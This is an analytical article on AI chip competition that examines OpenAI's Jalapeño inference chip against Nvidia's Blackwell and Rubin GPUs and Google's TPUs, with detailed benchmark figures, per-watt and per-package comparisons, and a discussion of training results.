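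The installed base at the end of 2025 doesn't support Tan's view that a few such companies account for the vast majority of demand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, under a quarter of the 16 million in operation. Google DeepMind probably used slightly less than half of Google's capacity, which brings the four to about 40% at most. Meta would add to this, but much of the world's AI computing was serving other purposes. However, Tan was talking about demand nine months later, and frontier model developers may well take a larger share of new chips than of old ones.

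Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. The five largest hyperscalers (companies that run data centres on a huge scale) are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Epoch AI, they owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They can best afford to develop their own chips, so if custom chips were displacing GPUs, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers should weaken first.

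Nvidia now reports those sales separately. In the October 2026 quarter, it sold $60.1 billion to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to other data-centre customers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Sales to the other customers had grown 195% in a year, which implies growth of about 70% for hyperscalers. Sales to hyperscalers may have grown more slowly because custom chips are taking some of their new work. Another possible cause is that hyperscalers also buy capacity from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, as Kress told analysts in August. Nvidia counts its sales to neoclouds in the other group.

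Nvidia's growth of 70% in a year also makes it hard to say that custom chips are replacing its GPUs in the ordinary sense. Amazon has one of the largest custom-chip programmes, yet Nvidia announced in August that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028. Each will be considerably more powerful than an H100, so together they will have more than twice the computing capacity of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had at the start of 2026.

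## OpenAI's tests of its Jalapeño chip against Nvidia's GPUs

The best published evidence for Toyo Keizai's other claim, that custom chips outperform GPUs, is the set of test results OpenAI released for Jalapeño on 25 August 2026. OpenAI compared the chip with two of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the GB200 and the newer GB300. Jalapeño produced more output per watt and responded faster on all three AI models tested.

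### How OpenAI ran the tests

OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. InferenceX sends requests to a system serving a language model and records how many tokens the system processes and how quickly each user receives an answer. It repeats this with different numbers of simultaneous users, because serving more users raises total output but slows each answer. The best results at each speed form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and one system is clearly better than another if its curve is higher at every speed.

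According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), SemiAnalysis runs the benchmark continuously on more than 1,000 chips, checks the accuracy of the model's answers at every setting, and mostly uses publicly available software configurations so that the results match what customers would get. OpenAI's engineers, by contrast, wrote and tuned their own software for Jalapeño. This gives the chip some advantage in the comparison, though OpenAI will also run its own tuned software in production.

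Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 with about 670 billion weights, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with a trillion. Anyone can download all three, so other companies' chips can run them too. OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the GB200 on GPT-OSS and with the GB300 on the other two. As TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* points out, OpenAI published no GB300 result for GPT-OSS, so Jalapeño's largest gain per watt is over the older GB200.

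OpenAI then divided each system's throughput by the rated power of its chips, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. The table gives each system's highest throughput per kilowatt and its shortest time to complete a request.

| Model | Nvidia system | Tokens/s per kW, Jalapeño | Tokens/s per kW, Nvidia | Gain | Time per request, Jalapeño | Time per request, Nvidia | Gain |
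|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9× | 1.03 s | 1.80 s | 1.7× |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7× | 1.65 s | 5.99 s | 3.6× |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5× | 1.56 s | 5.31 s | 3.4× |

A user would not get both gains at once. Jalapeño's shortest interval between tokens on DeepSeek R1 was 1.43 milliseconds, so 1,000 tokens take at least 1.43 seconds. The 1.65 seconds in the table is so close to this minimum that the system must have been lightly loaded, whereas the highest throughput comes from a heavily loaded system.

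OpenAI labels the throughput "mixed", which appears to mean that it counts prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. If so, about eight in nine are prompt tokens, which a chip can process in parallel. The throughput columns would then mostly reflect how fast a chip does arithmetic, and the time columns would mostly reflect how fast it generates tokens one after another. That may be why Jalapeño's lead on the two larger models is about twice as big in time as in throughput.

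### Output per watt and output per chip

The result changes if throughput is compared per chip package, which holds a processor and its memory, rather than per kilowatt. A package's throughput is its throughput per kilowatt multiplied by its rated power in kilowatts. On DeepSeek R1, for example, Jalapeño produces 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt and is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, so one package produces about 13,700 tokens per second.

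| Model | Tokens/s per package, Jalapeño | Tokens/s per package, Nvidia | Jalapeño relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,800 | 54,000 | 1.11× |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13,700 | 16,500 | 0.83× |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12,700 | 16,600 | 0.77× |

Jalapeño therefore produces more output per watt than Nvidia's GPUs on all three models, but less per package on two of them. TechRadar says reporting results per kilowatt involves a degree of cherry-picking. Output per package isn't neutral either, because a Blackwell package joins two large pieces of processor silicon, while Jalapeño has one, plus a smaller piece for communication. Per large piece of silicon, Jalapeño produces about 13,700 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1, and Blackwell about 8,200.

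Which measure matters depends on what the buyer is short of. *OpenAI Jalapeño: Better Than Nvidia Blackwell*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan, Xie, Nanos and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed outside account of the chip. It reports that OpenAI is limited by electrical power at its data centres, not by money or floor space. A company can order more chips in months, but connecting a site to more grid power often takes longer than building the site.

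A site with 100 megawatts for accelerators could power about 143,000 Jalapeños or 71,000 GB300 packages at their rated power. Running DeepSeek R1 at the rates above, the Jalapeños would process about 2.0 billion tokens a second and the GB300s 1.2 billion. The site would therefore process two-thirds more tokens with Jalapeños, even though each one is slower than a GB300. Its operator would also have to buy, install and maintain twice as many packages, so the comparison would be less favourable to Jalapeño if packages were scarcer than power.

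Nvidia prefers the same measure. Shan and colleagues quote its chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling an industry audience in 2026 that for a site with a gigawatt of power, "throughput per watt is revenue". Ian Buck, a vice-president at Nvidia, called total token throughput per megawatt the only key metric for each new generation, according to *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck* ("Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck"), Andy730's Chinese-language account of a talk.

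The comparison is weaker in its use of rated chip power. OpenAI measured Jalapeño's sustained power at 550 watts or less, so using the rating understates its efficiency, but OpenAI gave no measured figure for the Nvidia chips. Dividing by chip power also leaves out the power used by processors, switches and cooling. According to Shan and colleagues, a Jalapeño system of 128 chips takes up two racks and draws about 160 kilowatts. That is 1.25 kilowatts per chip, or 1.8 times the chip's rating. Nvidia's systems have overheads too, so including them could raise or lower the ratios. Shan and colleagues also compared the systems using the power that a whole site draws from the grid, and Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost all the settings they charted.

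### Where the 54- to 104-fold ratios come from

OpenAI also published much larger ratios, measured at the fastest speed per user that the Nvidia system reached on each model. At those speeds, Jalapeño's throughput per kilowatt was 54 times the GB200's on GPT-OSS, 56 times the GB300's on Kimi K2.5 and 104 times the GB300's on DeepSeek R1.

On DeepSeek R1, that speed was 169 tokens per second for each user. To go so fast, the GB300 has to serve very few users at once, and its throughput falls to 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, 1% of its peak. Jalapeño can reach 700 tokens per second for each user, so at 169 it still delivers 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt, 62% of its peak. The ratio is so large mainly because the GB300's throughput is so low at that speed.

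Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) describe the same effect in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, which compares two Nvidia generations. Vera Rubin's lead over the GB300 is 5.4-fold at 300 tokens per second per user, the highest speed the GB300 can reach. They attribute the size of that lead to the collapse in the GB300's performance, not to any further improvement in Rubin.

Their figures also show that the GB300 can exceed 169 tokens per second. It reached 300 on the same model with the same prompt and answer lengths, presumably with the help of speculative decoding, a software technique that OpenAI left out of its comparison. The 104-fold ratio would be much smaller with the GB300 set up that way. The large ratios do show that Jalapeño can serve many users at speeds that Blackwell, without that technique, can offer only to a few. That matters for AI agents, which have to wait for each answer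 before starting the next step.

### Why Jalapeño is fast

Jalapeño's newer memory is part of the explanation. The chip has HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and can read 15.4 terabytes a second from it, according to Shan and colleagues. A GB300 has the previous generation, HBM3E, and reads about 8 terabytes a second at twice the rated power. Jalapeño therefore has nearly four times the memory bandwidth per watt.

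Bandwidth can't be the whole reason, though. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, or roughly 20 gigabytes at four bits each. A single GB300 could read them in 2.5 milliseconds. The model doesn't fit in one GB300's memory, so the test must have spread it over several, which should have cut the reading time further. Yet the GB300's shortest interval between tokens was 5.9 milliseconds, so most of that time must have been spent on something other than reading weights.

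Shan and colleagues point to fixed delays, such as the time it takes to start each small program on the chip, synchronize the cores and fetch data through a complicated memory system. A GPU hides these delays by giving each core plenty of other work to do while it waits. That is efficient with hundreds of users, but a few users don't create enough work to keep the cores busy.

OpenAI designed Jalapeño to shorten the delays. Each group of cores reads mainly from its own nearby slice of the high-bandwidth memory, where software has already placed the weights and KV cache it needs. The cores still have to combine their partial results, but they do so in a few predictable patterns over a dedicated network on the chip. A second, general network carries the remaining traffic. Because most data travels only a short distance, the on-chip network can be simpler than Nvidia's, and Shan and colleagues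 credit this with saving a lot of power.

The chip has to predict which data a core will need and fetch it early, a technique called prefetching. The drawback of this design is that the core has to wait when the prediction is wrong. TechInsights notes that the usual alternative, in which software schedules every transfer, is more predictable. OpenAI uses Codex, its AI coding system, to search for versions of each program that fetch data at the right time. This seems to work quickly, as Shan and colleagues saw throughput at some speeds more than double in less than two weeks.

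OpenAI also chose to let every Jalapeño chip both process prompts and generate answers. Nvidia's best results often depend on splitting these jobs between separate groups of chips, because each group can be tuned for its own job. But the balance between prompts and answers changes during the day, so a fixed split leaves some chips idle while requests queue for others. Up to 2,048 Jalapeño chips in 16 double-rack systems can work as one connected unit, which leaves room for models much larger than the ones tested.

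None of these choices depends on the details of OpenAI's own models. Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño a general inference chip and reject the common description of it as specialised for OpenAI's models. The results support them, since two of the three models tested came from other companies, and OpenAI says none of the three was part of its original production plan. Hock Tan argues that companies gain by designing chips around their own workloads, but Jalapeño seems to gain mostly by giving up training and starting from a clean design, and a chip company that sells to everyone could do both.

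### What SemiAnalysis checked

SemiAnalysis had more access to Jalapeño than any other outside firm that has published an account of it. Shan and colleagues visited OpenAI's laboratory and watched its engineers run InferenceX on the chip. They also confirmed that the models scored about as well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as they did on Nvidia chips. These scores rule out the possibility that Jalapeño was fast only because its arithmetic was too imprecise to give good answers.

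But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis did not run the full benchmark itself. It also saw no results from its newer test, AgentX, which it considers a better guide to real use. AgentX replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. The agents send many requests in a row and call other agents, and the accumulated text can exceed a million tokens. According to Quilici and colleagues, a system can reuse more than 95% of the stored results from earlier steps.

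This puts a different load on the hardware from a single prompt of 8,000 tokens. If an agent's history is 100,000 tokens long and the system can reuse 95% of it, the chip has to process only 5,000 new tokens, but it needs the stored results for all 100,000. Memory capacity then matters more and arithmetic less, and the software has to send each request to the chips that already hold the right history. Jalapeño's high bandwidth should help with this work, but it isn't yet clear whether OpenAI's new software manages the stored results as well as Nvidia's does.

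OpenAI also did not test the most capable open models. Nvidia and AMD had already published AgentX results for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are larger and newer and therefore harder to run well on a new chip. OpenAI says Jalapeño's lead widened in internal tests on its own frontier models, which are the ones the chip will mostly run. It gave no figures, so this is the hardest part of its case to check.

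### Jalapeño against Vera Rubin

TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* reports that OpenAI acknowledged it did not test Jalapeño against Vera Rubin. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin the fairer rival. Like Jalapeño, Rubin uses HBM4, and Nvidia sent its final design to the factory in October 2025, a month before OpenAI sent Jalapeño's. They would expect a custom chip with newer memory to beat Blackwell.

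They therefore compared OpenAI's numbers with Rubin results that CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, had published in July. Both sets of tests used DeepSeek R1 with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. In this comparison, Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin and about as many per dollar.

Jalapeño's lead is more impressive because Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model, or an extra part of the main one, quickly guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those that match what it would have written. This saves time because the chip reads the weights once for several tokens. A chip that can make 80 passes a second would give a user up to 240 tokens a second if each pass yielded three tokens on average.

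CoreWeave says it ran Rubin with all the major optimisations, including multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, while OpenAI's results used none of them. Shan and colleagues estimate that multi-token prediction cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five, and they expect Jalapeño to benefit when OpenAI adds it. The gain will probably be smaller on a heavily loaded system, where the arithmetic units have less spare time to check the predicted tokens.

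Jalapeño's advantage is clearest at high speeds. Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's output at 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt when each user gets 300 tokens a second, and at 70,703 when each gets 350. Jalapeño's top speed on the same model is 700 tokens a second per user, without speculative decoding.

Jalapeño's lead over Rubin is less certain in cheap, high-volume serving. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin's output per megawatt was about twice the GB300's at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second per user. Jalapeño's peak throughput per kilowatt was 1.7 times the GB300's on the same model. The two ratios use slightly different measures, so they don't establish which chip is ahead, but they suggest that Jalapeño and Rubin are close when speed for each user doesn't matter much.

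CoreWeave ran the Rubin tests on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the results. Ibarra and colleagues also think DeepSeek R1 is too small a model to show the full benefit of Rubin's larger and faster memory. Both chips will improve. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI already has a revised Jalapeño at the factory that should deliver about 25% more performance per watt, and Nvidia has only begun to tune its software for Rubin.

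### Nvidia's newer results

Nvidia has since published more Rubin results, but they compare Rubin only with Nvidia's older GB300. They are still relevant to Jalapeño because they show how much a chip's lead depends on the test.

| Test of Rubin against the GB300 | Measure | Rubin's gain |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's July results, DeepSeek R1 | Output per megawatt | About 2× to 5.4× |
| AgentX, August, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Throughput per megawatt | Up to 30× |
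| MLPerf Inference v6.1, September | Throughput | Up to 3.7× |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, November, Kimi K3 | Throughput per kilowatt | 11× |

The AgentX figure, from Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, is Nvidia's own measurement, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. The September MLPerf result is from Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. MLPerf is a family of benchmarks run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. In some MLPerf tests, Nvidia's gain is much smaller than its best figure. On DeepSeek R1, Nvidia lists 1,183,327 tokens per second for 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 for 288 GB300s. Each Rubin therefore processes about 16,400 tokens per second, 1.75 times as many as the 9,400 for each GB300.

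The November result comes from a test of AI agents doing coding and office work. Nvidia (2026) compared the systems at settings that gave each user at least 50 tokens a second. Rubin produced 41,414 tokens a second from 101 kilowatts, or 410 per kilowatt, and the GB300 produced 2,210 from 60 kilowatts, or 37 per kilowatt. The Rubin system handled 1,024 requests at once on 32 GPUs, while the GB300 system handled 48 on 48 GPUs. One request per GPU suggests that the GB300 was near the highest speed per user it could reach, where the ratio between the two systems becomes very large. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet Rubin's.

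These results make it hard to rank Jalapeño against Rubin. Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 comes from short, single requests, where Rubin's lead over the GB300 was also fairly small. Rubin gains far more on long agent sessions, which Quilici and colleagues say now dominate the use of AI systems. Jalapeño might gain just as much from its own HBM4 memory, but OpenAI would have to run it on AgentX or a similar test to find out.

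In its public reply to OpenAI, Nvidia did not dispute the numbers. On its earnings call in late August, Huang said that Nvidia was building something completely different, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋回应OpenAI自研芯片* (2026) ("Jensen Huang responds to OpenAI's in-house chip"). He described Nvidia's product as a platform that covers every stage of AI work and can be used in any cloud. That is a fair description of how the companies' products differ, but it doesn't answer which chip runs a finished model more efficiently.

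### What Broadcom shipped

The tests support Tan's claim that a company with a chip for its own workloads "will outperform any GPU", but only for one chip and only for inference, because they don't cover training. Jalapeño delivered more inference performance per watt than Blackwell, and SemiAnalysis's comparison puts it at least level with early Rubin systems.

Jalapeño is weak evidence that companies in general can beat GPUs by designing chips for their own workloads. Shan and colleagues write that first-generation chips are usually not competitive and treat Jalapeño as an exception. They also say that Meta's and Microsoft's custom-chip programmes have yet to succeed, despite starting much earlier than OpenAI's. Meta and Microsoft also know their own workloads well, so that knowledge can't be enough to beat a GPU.

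Tan also listed Jalapeño among the chips that Broadcom shipped in the quarter to 2 August. That is consistent with OpenAI's account, but "shipped" can suggest that the chip was further along than it was. In June, OpenAI was running models in its laboratory on engineering samples (early chips for testing) at the speed and power it planned for production. In late August, SemiAnalysis still described the chips as engineering samples and expected OpenAI to have nothing else for some time. Jalapeño therefore probably contributed little to the 3.5-fold growth in XPU shipments.

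OpenAI expects to have a limited number of systems in place by the end of 2026 and more capacity in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Axios that OpenAI needs so many of the chips itself that he can't imagine when it could sell them to others.

Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI and its partners to collect reliability data until January and then aim for 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. At 160 kilowatts per 128-chip system, that would be about 625 systems, or 80,000 chips. Production is due to increase gradually through 2027, with most output near the end of the year. By then Nvidia will have been shipping Vera Rubin for more than a year.

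## Google's TPUs against Nvidia's GPUs, in running and in training models

Jalapeño has the most impressive test results of Broadcom's XPUs, but Google's Ironwood is the one Broadcom said it shipped in high volume, so TPU performance matters more for interpreting the August quarter. On the September call, Tan said Ironwood's successor, the TPU 8i, was comparable to Nvidia's Vera Rubin and possibly better. In Statementdog's transcript, he gave no measurements to support this and didn't say whether he was comparing single chips, whole systems, or output per watt or per dollar.

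### Specifications

The table lists each chip's peak speed in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second), its memory and its power. The FP8 and FP4 formats store each number in eight and four bits, respectively. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Rated power | Chips in one linked system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 4.6 petaflops (FP8) | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | – | 9,216 |
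| TPU 8i | 10.1 petaflops (FP4) | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | – | 1,152 |
| TPU 8t | 12.6 petaflops (FP4) | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | – | 9,600 |
| GB300 | – | 288 GB | about 8 TB/s | 1,400 W | 72 |
| Vera Rubin | 35 petaflops (FP4) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 1,800–2,300 W | 72 |

The figures for the 8i and 8t come from NAND Research, Ironwood's speed comes from The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, and Rubin's speed and memory come from Tom's Hardware. Ironwood's memory and bandwidth are calculated from Tom's Hardware's report that the 8t has 12.5% more memory and 11.5% less bandwidth than Ironwood. Rubin's power is double SemiAnalysis's figure for each of its two processor dies.

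Chip for chip, these figures don't support Tan's claim. Rubin has 3.5 times the 8i's peak arithmetic and 2.6 times its memory bandwidth, with the same amount of memory. The 8i could still match Rubin per watt if it used much less power. It would have to draw about 700 to 900 watts to equal Rubin's bandwidth per watt, and about 520 to 660 watts to equal Rubin's arithmetic per watt. Google compares its two eighth-generation chips only with Ironwood, its previous TPU, and says both deliver up to twice the performance per watt, according to a daily.dev summary of its technical post.

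Published accounts also differ on which company helped Google design which chip. NAND Research and The Next Web, writing about Google's announcement, credit MediaTek with the 8i and Broadcom with the 8t, and expect both chips in late 2027. Tan said in September that Broadcom worked on the 8i and MediaTek on the 8t, and that Broadcom had already begun production shipments of the 8i. His account is probably right, because it is later and concerns his own company's deliveries.

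Peak figures in different formats are not directly comparable. A four-bit number can have only 16 values, compared with 256 for an eight-bit number. Multipliers for four-bit numbers take up less room, so a chip can hold more of them, and four-bit weights need half as much memory and take half as long to read. But four-bit numbers also introduce more rounding error, which can make a model's answers worse. Ironwood has no circuits for FP4 arithmetic, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, so its 4.6 petaflops are in FP8.

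Rubin's 35 petaflops in FP4 is 7.6 times Ironwood's 4.6 petaflops in FP8. If Rubin ran at half that speed in FP8, it would be 3.8 times as fast as Ironwood in the same format, but chips don't all gain the same amount from FP4. The heise online article *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists a full system of 1,152 TPU 8i chips at 11.6 exaflops (11,600 petaflops) in FP8, or 10.1 petaflops per chip. NAND Research gives the same per-chip figure for FP4. Either the 8i is no faster in FP4 than in FP8, or one of the two sources labels the format incorrectly.

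### Linking many weaker chips

Google can make up for weaker chips by using more of them on each task. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of four bits each, or 500 gigabytes, and the system has to read all of them on every pass. Eight Rubins splitting the work have a combined bandwidth of 176 terabytes a second and finish in 2.8 milliseconds. Twenty-one of Google's 8i chips would take the same time.

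This works only if the chips can combine their partial results quickly, because they have to do so many times on each pass. Nvidia's fastest links join 72 GPUs in a rack, and traffic between racks uses a slower network. Google's fast links join up to 1,152 TPU 8i chips with about 332 terabytes of memory, 16 times as much as a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. A very large model, or the KV caches of a very large number of users, can therefore spread across many more TPUs than GPUs before the slower network becomes a limit. The operator still has to buy, power and maintain the extra chips.

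The distance between chips in a system also matters. Ironwood's network is a three-dimensional torus, in which each chip connects to six neighbours and the chips at opposite edges also connect to each other. In a torus of about 1,000 chips, a message may have to cross up to 16 links. The 8i has a new network called Boardfly that reduces this maximum to about seven, according to Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) in the SemiAnalysis article *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They expect this network and the 8i's FP4 arithmetic to make the 8i competitive with Rubin racks. This forecast is the best outside support for Tan's statement, but SemiAnalysis had not yet tested an 8i.

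### The systolic array

TPUs do most of their arithmetic in systolic arrays, the grids of multiplying units that Jalapeño also uses. Each array in Ironwood has 256 by 256 cells. A cell multiplies each input number that reaches it by its stored weight, adds the product to a running total from the cell before it and passes the total on. The finished sums come out at the far edge, and the array saves time and power by not sending the running totals to memory and back along the way.

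The grid is efficient only when the work fills it. If a matrix is narrower than 256, the software pads it with zeros, and the cells that multiply those zeros contribute nothing. Ibarra and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Its attention calculations, which relate each token to earlier ones, use matrices 128 wide and leave half of the grid idle. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models use a width of 64, which leaves three-quarters idle. The loss affects only the attention calculations, but a GPU works on smaller blocks and loses very little on the same shapes.

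Padding can waste memory as well as arithmetic. In one case that Ibarra and colleagues describe, padding filled half of each block in a TPU's KV cache. After engineers rearranged the data, the chip could store the earlier tokens of twice as many conversations. Throughput rose 16.5% with 128 simultaneous requests, because new requests no longer had to wait for space.

A model that fits the TPU's grid needs weeks of tuning, while one that doesn't may need new kernels before it runs as well as it would on a GPU. Ibarra and colleagues say it is rational for Google to start with models that fit. The earliest published results may therefore overstate the performance a customer would get from a TPU with a model chosen at random.

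### Inference tests

*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 5 November 2026) reports the most recent inference results for TPUs. These are Ironwood's first scores on AgentX, SemiAnalysis's test with long agent sessions. The paper measures tokens per dollar, using SemiAnalysis's estimates of what an outside customer pays for each system.

| Model | Format on Ironwood | Ironwood's tokens per dollar |
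|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | FP8 | Ahead of GB300 in FP8 at every speed, about level with GB300 in FP4 |
| GLM-5.2 | FP8 | 1.2 to 2.7 times B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in FP8, but behind Nvidia's chips in FP4 |
| Kimi K3 | Four-bit weights | 1.15 to 2.5 times GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X, competitive with GB300 |
| Muse Spark Open | Four-bit weights | Competitive |

Meta designed Muse Spark with GPUs in mind, so its result is a useful check on the worry that the tested models favour TPUs. Ironwood was competitive on Muse Spark but not clearly ahead. RadixArk submitted the Muse Spark result and Inferact submitted the one for Kimi K3. Both are software companies that work with Google on TPU support.

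Nvidia responded to the Qwen3.5 result with a new GB300 configuration in FP4. Shan and colleagues found that Ironwood still delivered 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar across most of the range. Elsewhere in the article they report rough parity, so the size of Ironwood's lead is uncertain. They think Nvidia could regain a slight lead by using FP4 against Ironwood's FP8, but would not lead on every model if both used FP8.

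The comparison with GB300 leaves out the newest chips, Google's 8i and Nvidia's Rubin. Ironwood's results are weak evidence of how the 8i would perform against Rubin, which in Nvidia's tests produced far more output per watt than the GB300 on long agent sessions. Customers choosing hardware for 2027 will mostly choose between the two newer chips.

In SemiAnalysis's earlier test, published on 7 September, Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 in FP8 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. At 20 tokens a second for each user, an Ironwood chip processed 9,364 tokens a second, about 5% more than a B200 or a B300. But over most of the range of speeds, Ironwood did not outperform the GPUs chip for chip.

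At that setting, Ironwood delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Its throughput was only 5% higher, so nearly all of the advantage came from its lower hourly cost. These ratios imply that SemiAnalysis put the hourly cost of running a B200 about 43% above Ironwood's, and that of a B300 about 87% above. At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood's tokens cost 19% less than the B200's and 34% less than the B300's, even though the GPUs had higher throughput per chip.

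Ironwood also took longer to produce the first token at the most favourable setting, averaging 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. The extra delay would matter little for processing documents overnight, but quite a lot in a chat or for an agent that makes many short requests.

The September comparison excluded two techniques that Nvidia's software already supported well: speculative decoding, and processing prompts and generating answers on separate chips. When Ibarra and colleagues let a GB300 rack use separate chips, it had an advantage of about 30% per dollar in the middle of the range. By November, TPU software could also split the work this way, and Ironwood had overtaken the GB300 on the same model in FP8. The tests weren't identical, but a 30% gap evidently depends as much on a few months of software work as on the chips.

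MLPerf would be a useful independent check on inference, but it has no results for Ironwood. The last TPU Google entered was Trillium, the generation before Ironwood, in April 2025, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Google didn't enter a TPU in the next two rounds. Its cloud business took part in the April 2026 round, but Nvidia lists it among the partners that used Nvidia's hardware.

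HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) names AMD, Nvidia and Intel as participants in the September round and mentions no TPU. It reports that a system of 72 Rubins was 95% faster than one of 72 GB300s. Because Google is absent, the public evidence for TPUs in inference comes almost entirely from one research firm's benchmark, though its absence doesn't show that TPUs would have done badly. Even the companies that enter are hard to compare. The Decoder points out that in the April round they chose different models and systems of very different sizes.

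SemiAnalysis's results also show that the best chip Broadcom works on is not the one it ships in volume. The firm wrote in August that Jalapeño had beaten every Google chip it had been able to test. Ironwood's results are good for a chip that customers can already get in large numbers, but they are stronger evidence of value for money than of speed.

### Training

Training, unlike running a model, requires chips to keep the intermediate results of each step in memory until they have calculated how to adjust the weights. Thousands of chips then have to combine their adjustments before the next step can begin, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Large linked systems help reduce these delays. Google's optical switches, which redirect light with mirrors, can route traffic around a failed Ironwood chip in seconds, according to Ibarra and colleagues.

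The most direct test is MLPerf Training, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. It covers image generation and recommendation as well as language models. In the latest round, on 16 November 2026, Google (2026) published ten results, some on its Ironwood TPUs and some on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia, reports that the company's platform won every test and was the only one with results on all of them. According to NVIDIA (2026), Rubin performed up to twice as well as Blackwell Ultra.

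Schilling (2026) sums up the round in the headline of *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German article for the hardware site Hardwareluxx, as Nvidia scaling to 10,240 GPUs and Google keeping pace. This is encouraging for TPUs but not conclusive, because Google's entries include runs on Nvidia chips. Google's Ironwood TPU held none of the records, but Google has at least tested it publicly in training, which it has not done for inference in MLPerf.

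The fastest time also depends heavily on how many chips a company can assemble. In June's round, CoreWeave trained the benchmark version of DeepSeek-V3 in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s and in 2.02 minutes on 8,192, according to its statement in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026). Four times as many chips made the run 2.7 times as fast. A record on 8,192 GPUs therefore shows that Nvidia's systems scale well, but not that training on each GPU costs less or uses less power than training on a TPU.

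MLCommons (2026) lists Google among the 24 organisations in the June round. Google's statement describes results across several NVLink domains, and NVLink is Nvidia's connection between GPUs, so at least those results came from Nvidia hardware. Google sells time on both TPUs and GPUs and has a commercial reason to show that its cloud runs GPUs well.

Models that companies have trained are stronger evidence than a benchmark that finishes in minutes. Ibarra and colleagues note that every generation of Google's Gemini models runs on TPUs, and Google's technical reports on earlier generations describe training them on TPUs. TPUs can therefore train frontier models. But Google is a special case because its researchers can design a model to fit the chip and ask the chip's designers for changes.

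Anthropic is a more informative example, because it had to adapt its work to hardware that another company designed. Ibarra and colleagues say it has committed to more than a million Ironwoods and uses them mainly for training, but also for inference. So although Tan describes Ironwood as optimised for inference, it can also be used for training. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium, however, so no particular Claude model can be credited to TPUs alone.

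Neither company's experience shows that TPUs train models better than GPUs do. Showing that would require training the same model to the same quality on both chips and comparing the cost and power use of each run. Anthropic may also have chosen TPUs because it could get them in large numbers at a good price.

Google's next training chip, the 8t, has about a third of Rubin's peak arithmetic speed. A full system of 9,600 chips reaches 121 exaflops in FP4, equal to 3,456 Rubins or 48 of Nvidia's racks. Tom's Hardware reports that Google chose older, slower memory for the 8t, apparently to improve manufacturing yields and reduce costs. Google seems to be aiming for cheap capacity at a huge scale rather than the fastest chip. Tan says the 8t is MediaTek's project, so even a clear win over Rubin in training would not support his claims about Broadcom's chips.

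### Software and access

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is one of the main reasons companies keep buying GPUs. Developers have built AI software on it for years, so a new model usually works on Nvidia's chips first. Ibarra and colleagues report that release-day support for new models in vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving models, concentrates on Nvidia. Release-day support for AMD's chips is passable, and in September there was not yet any for TPUs.

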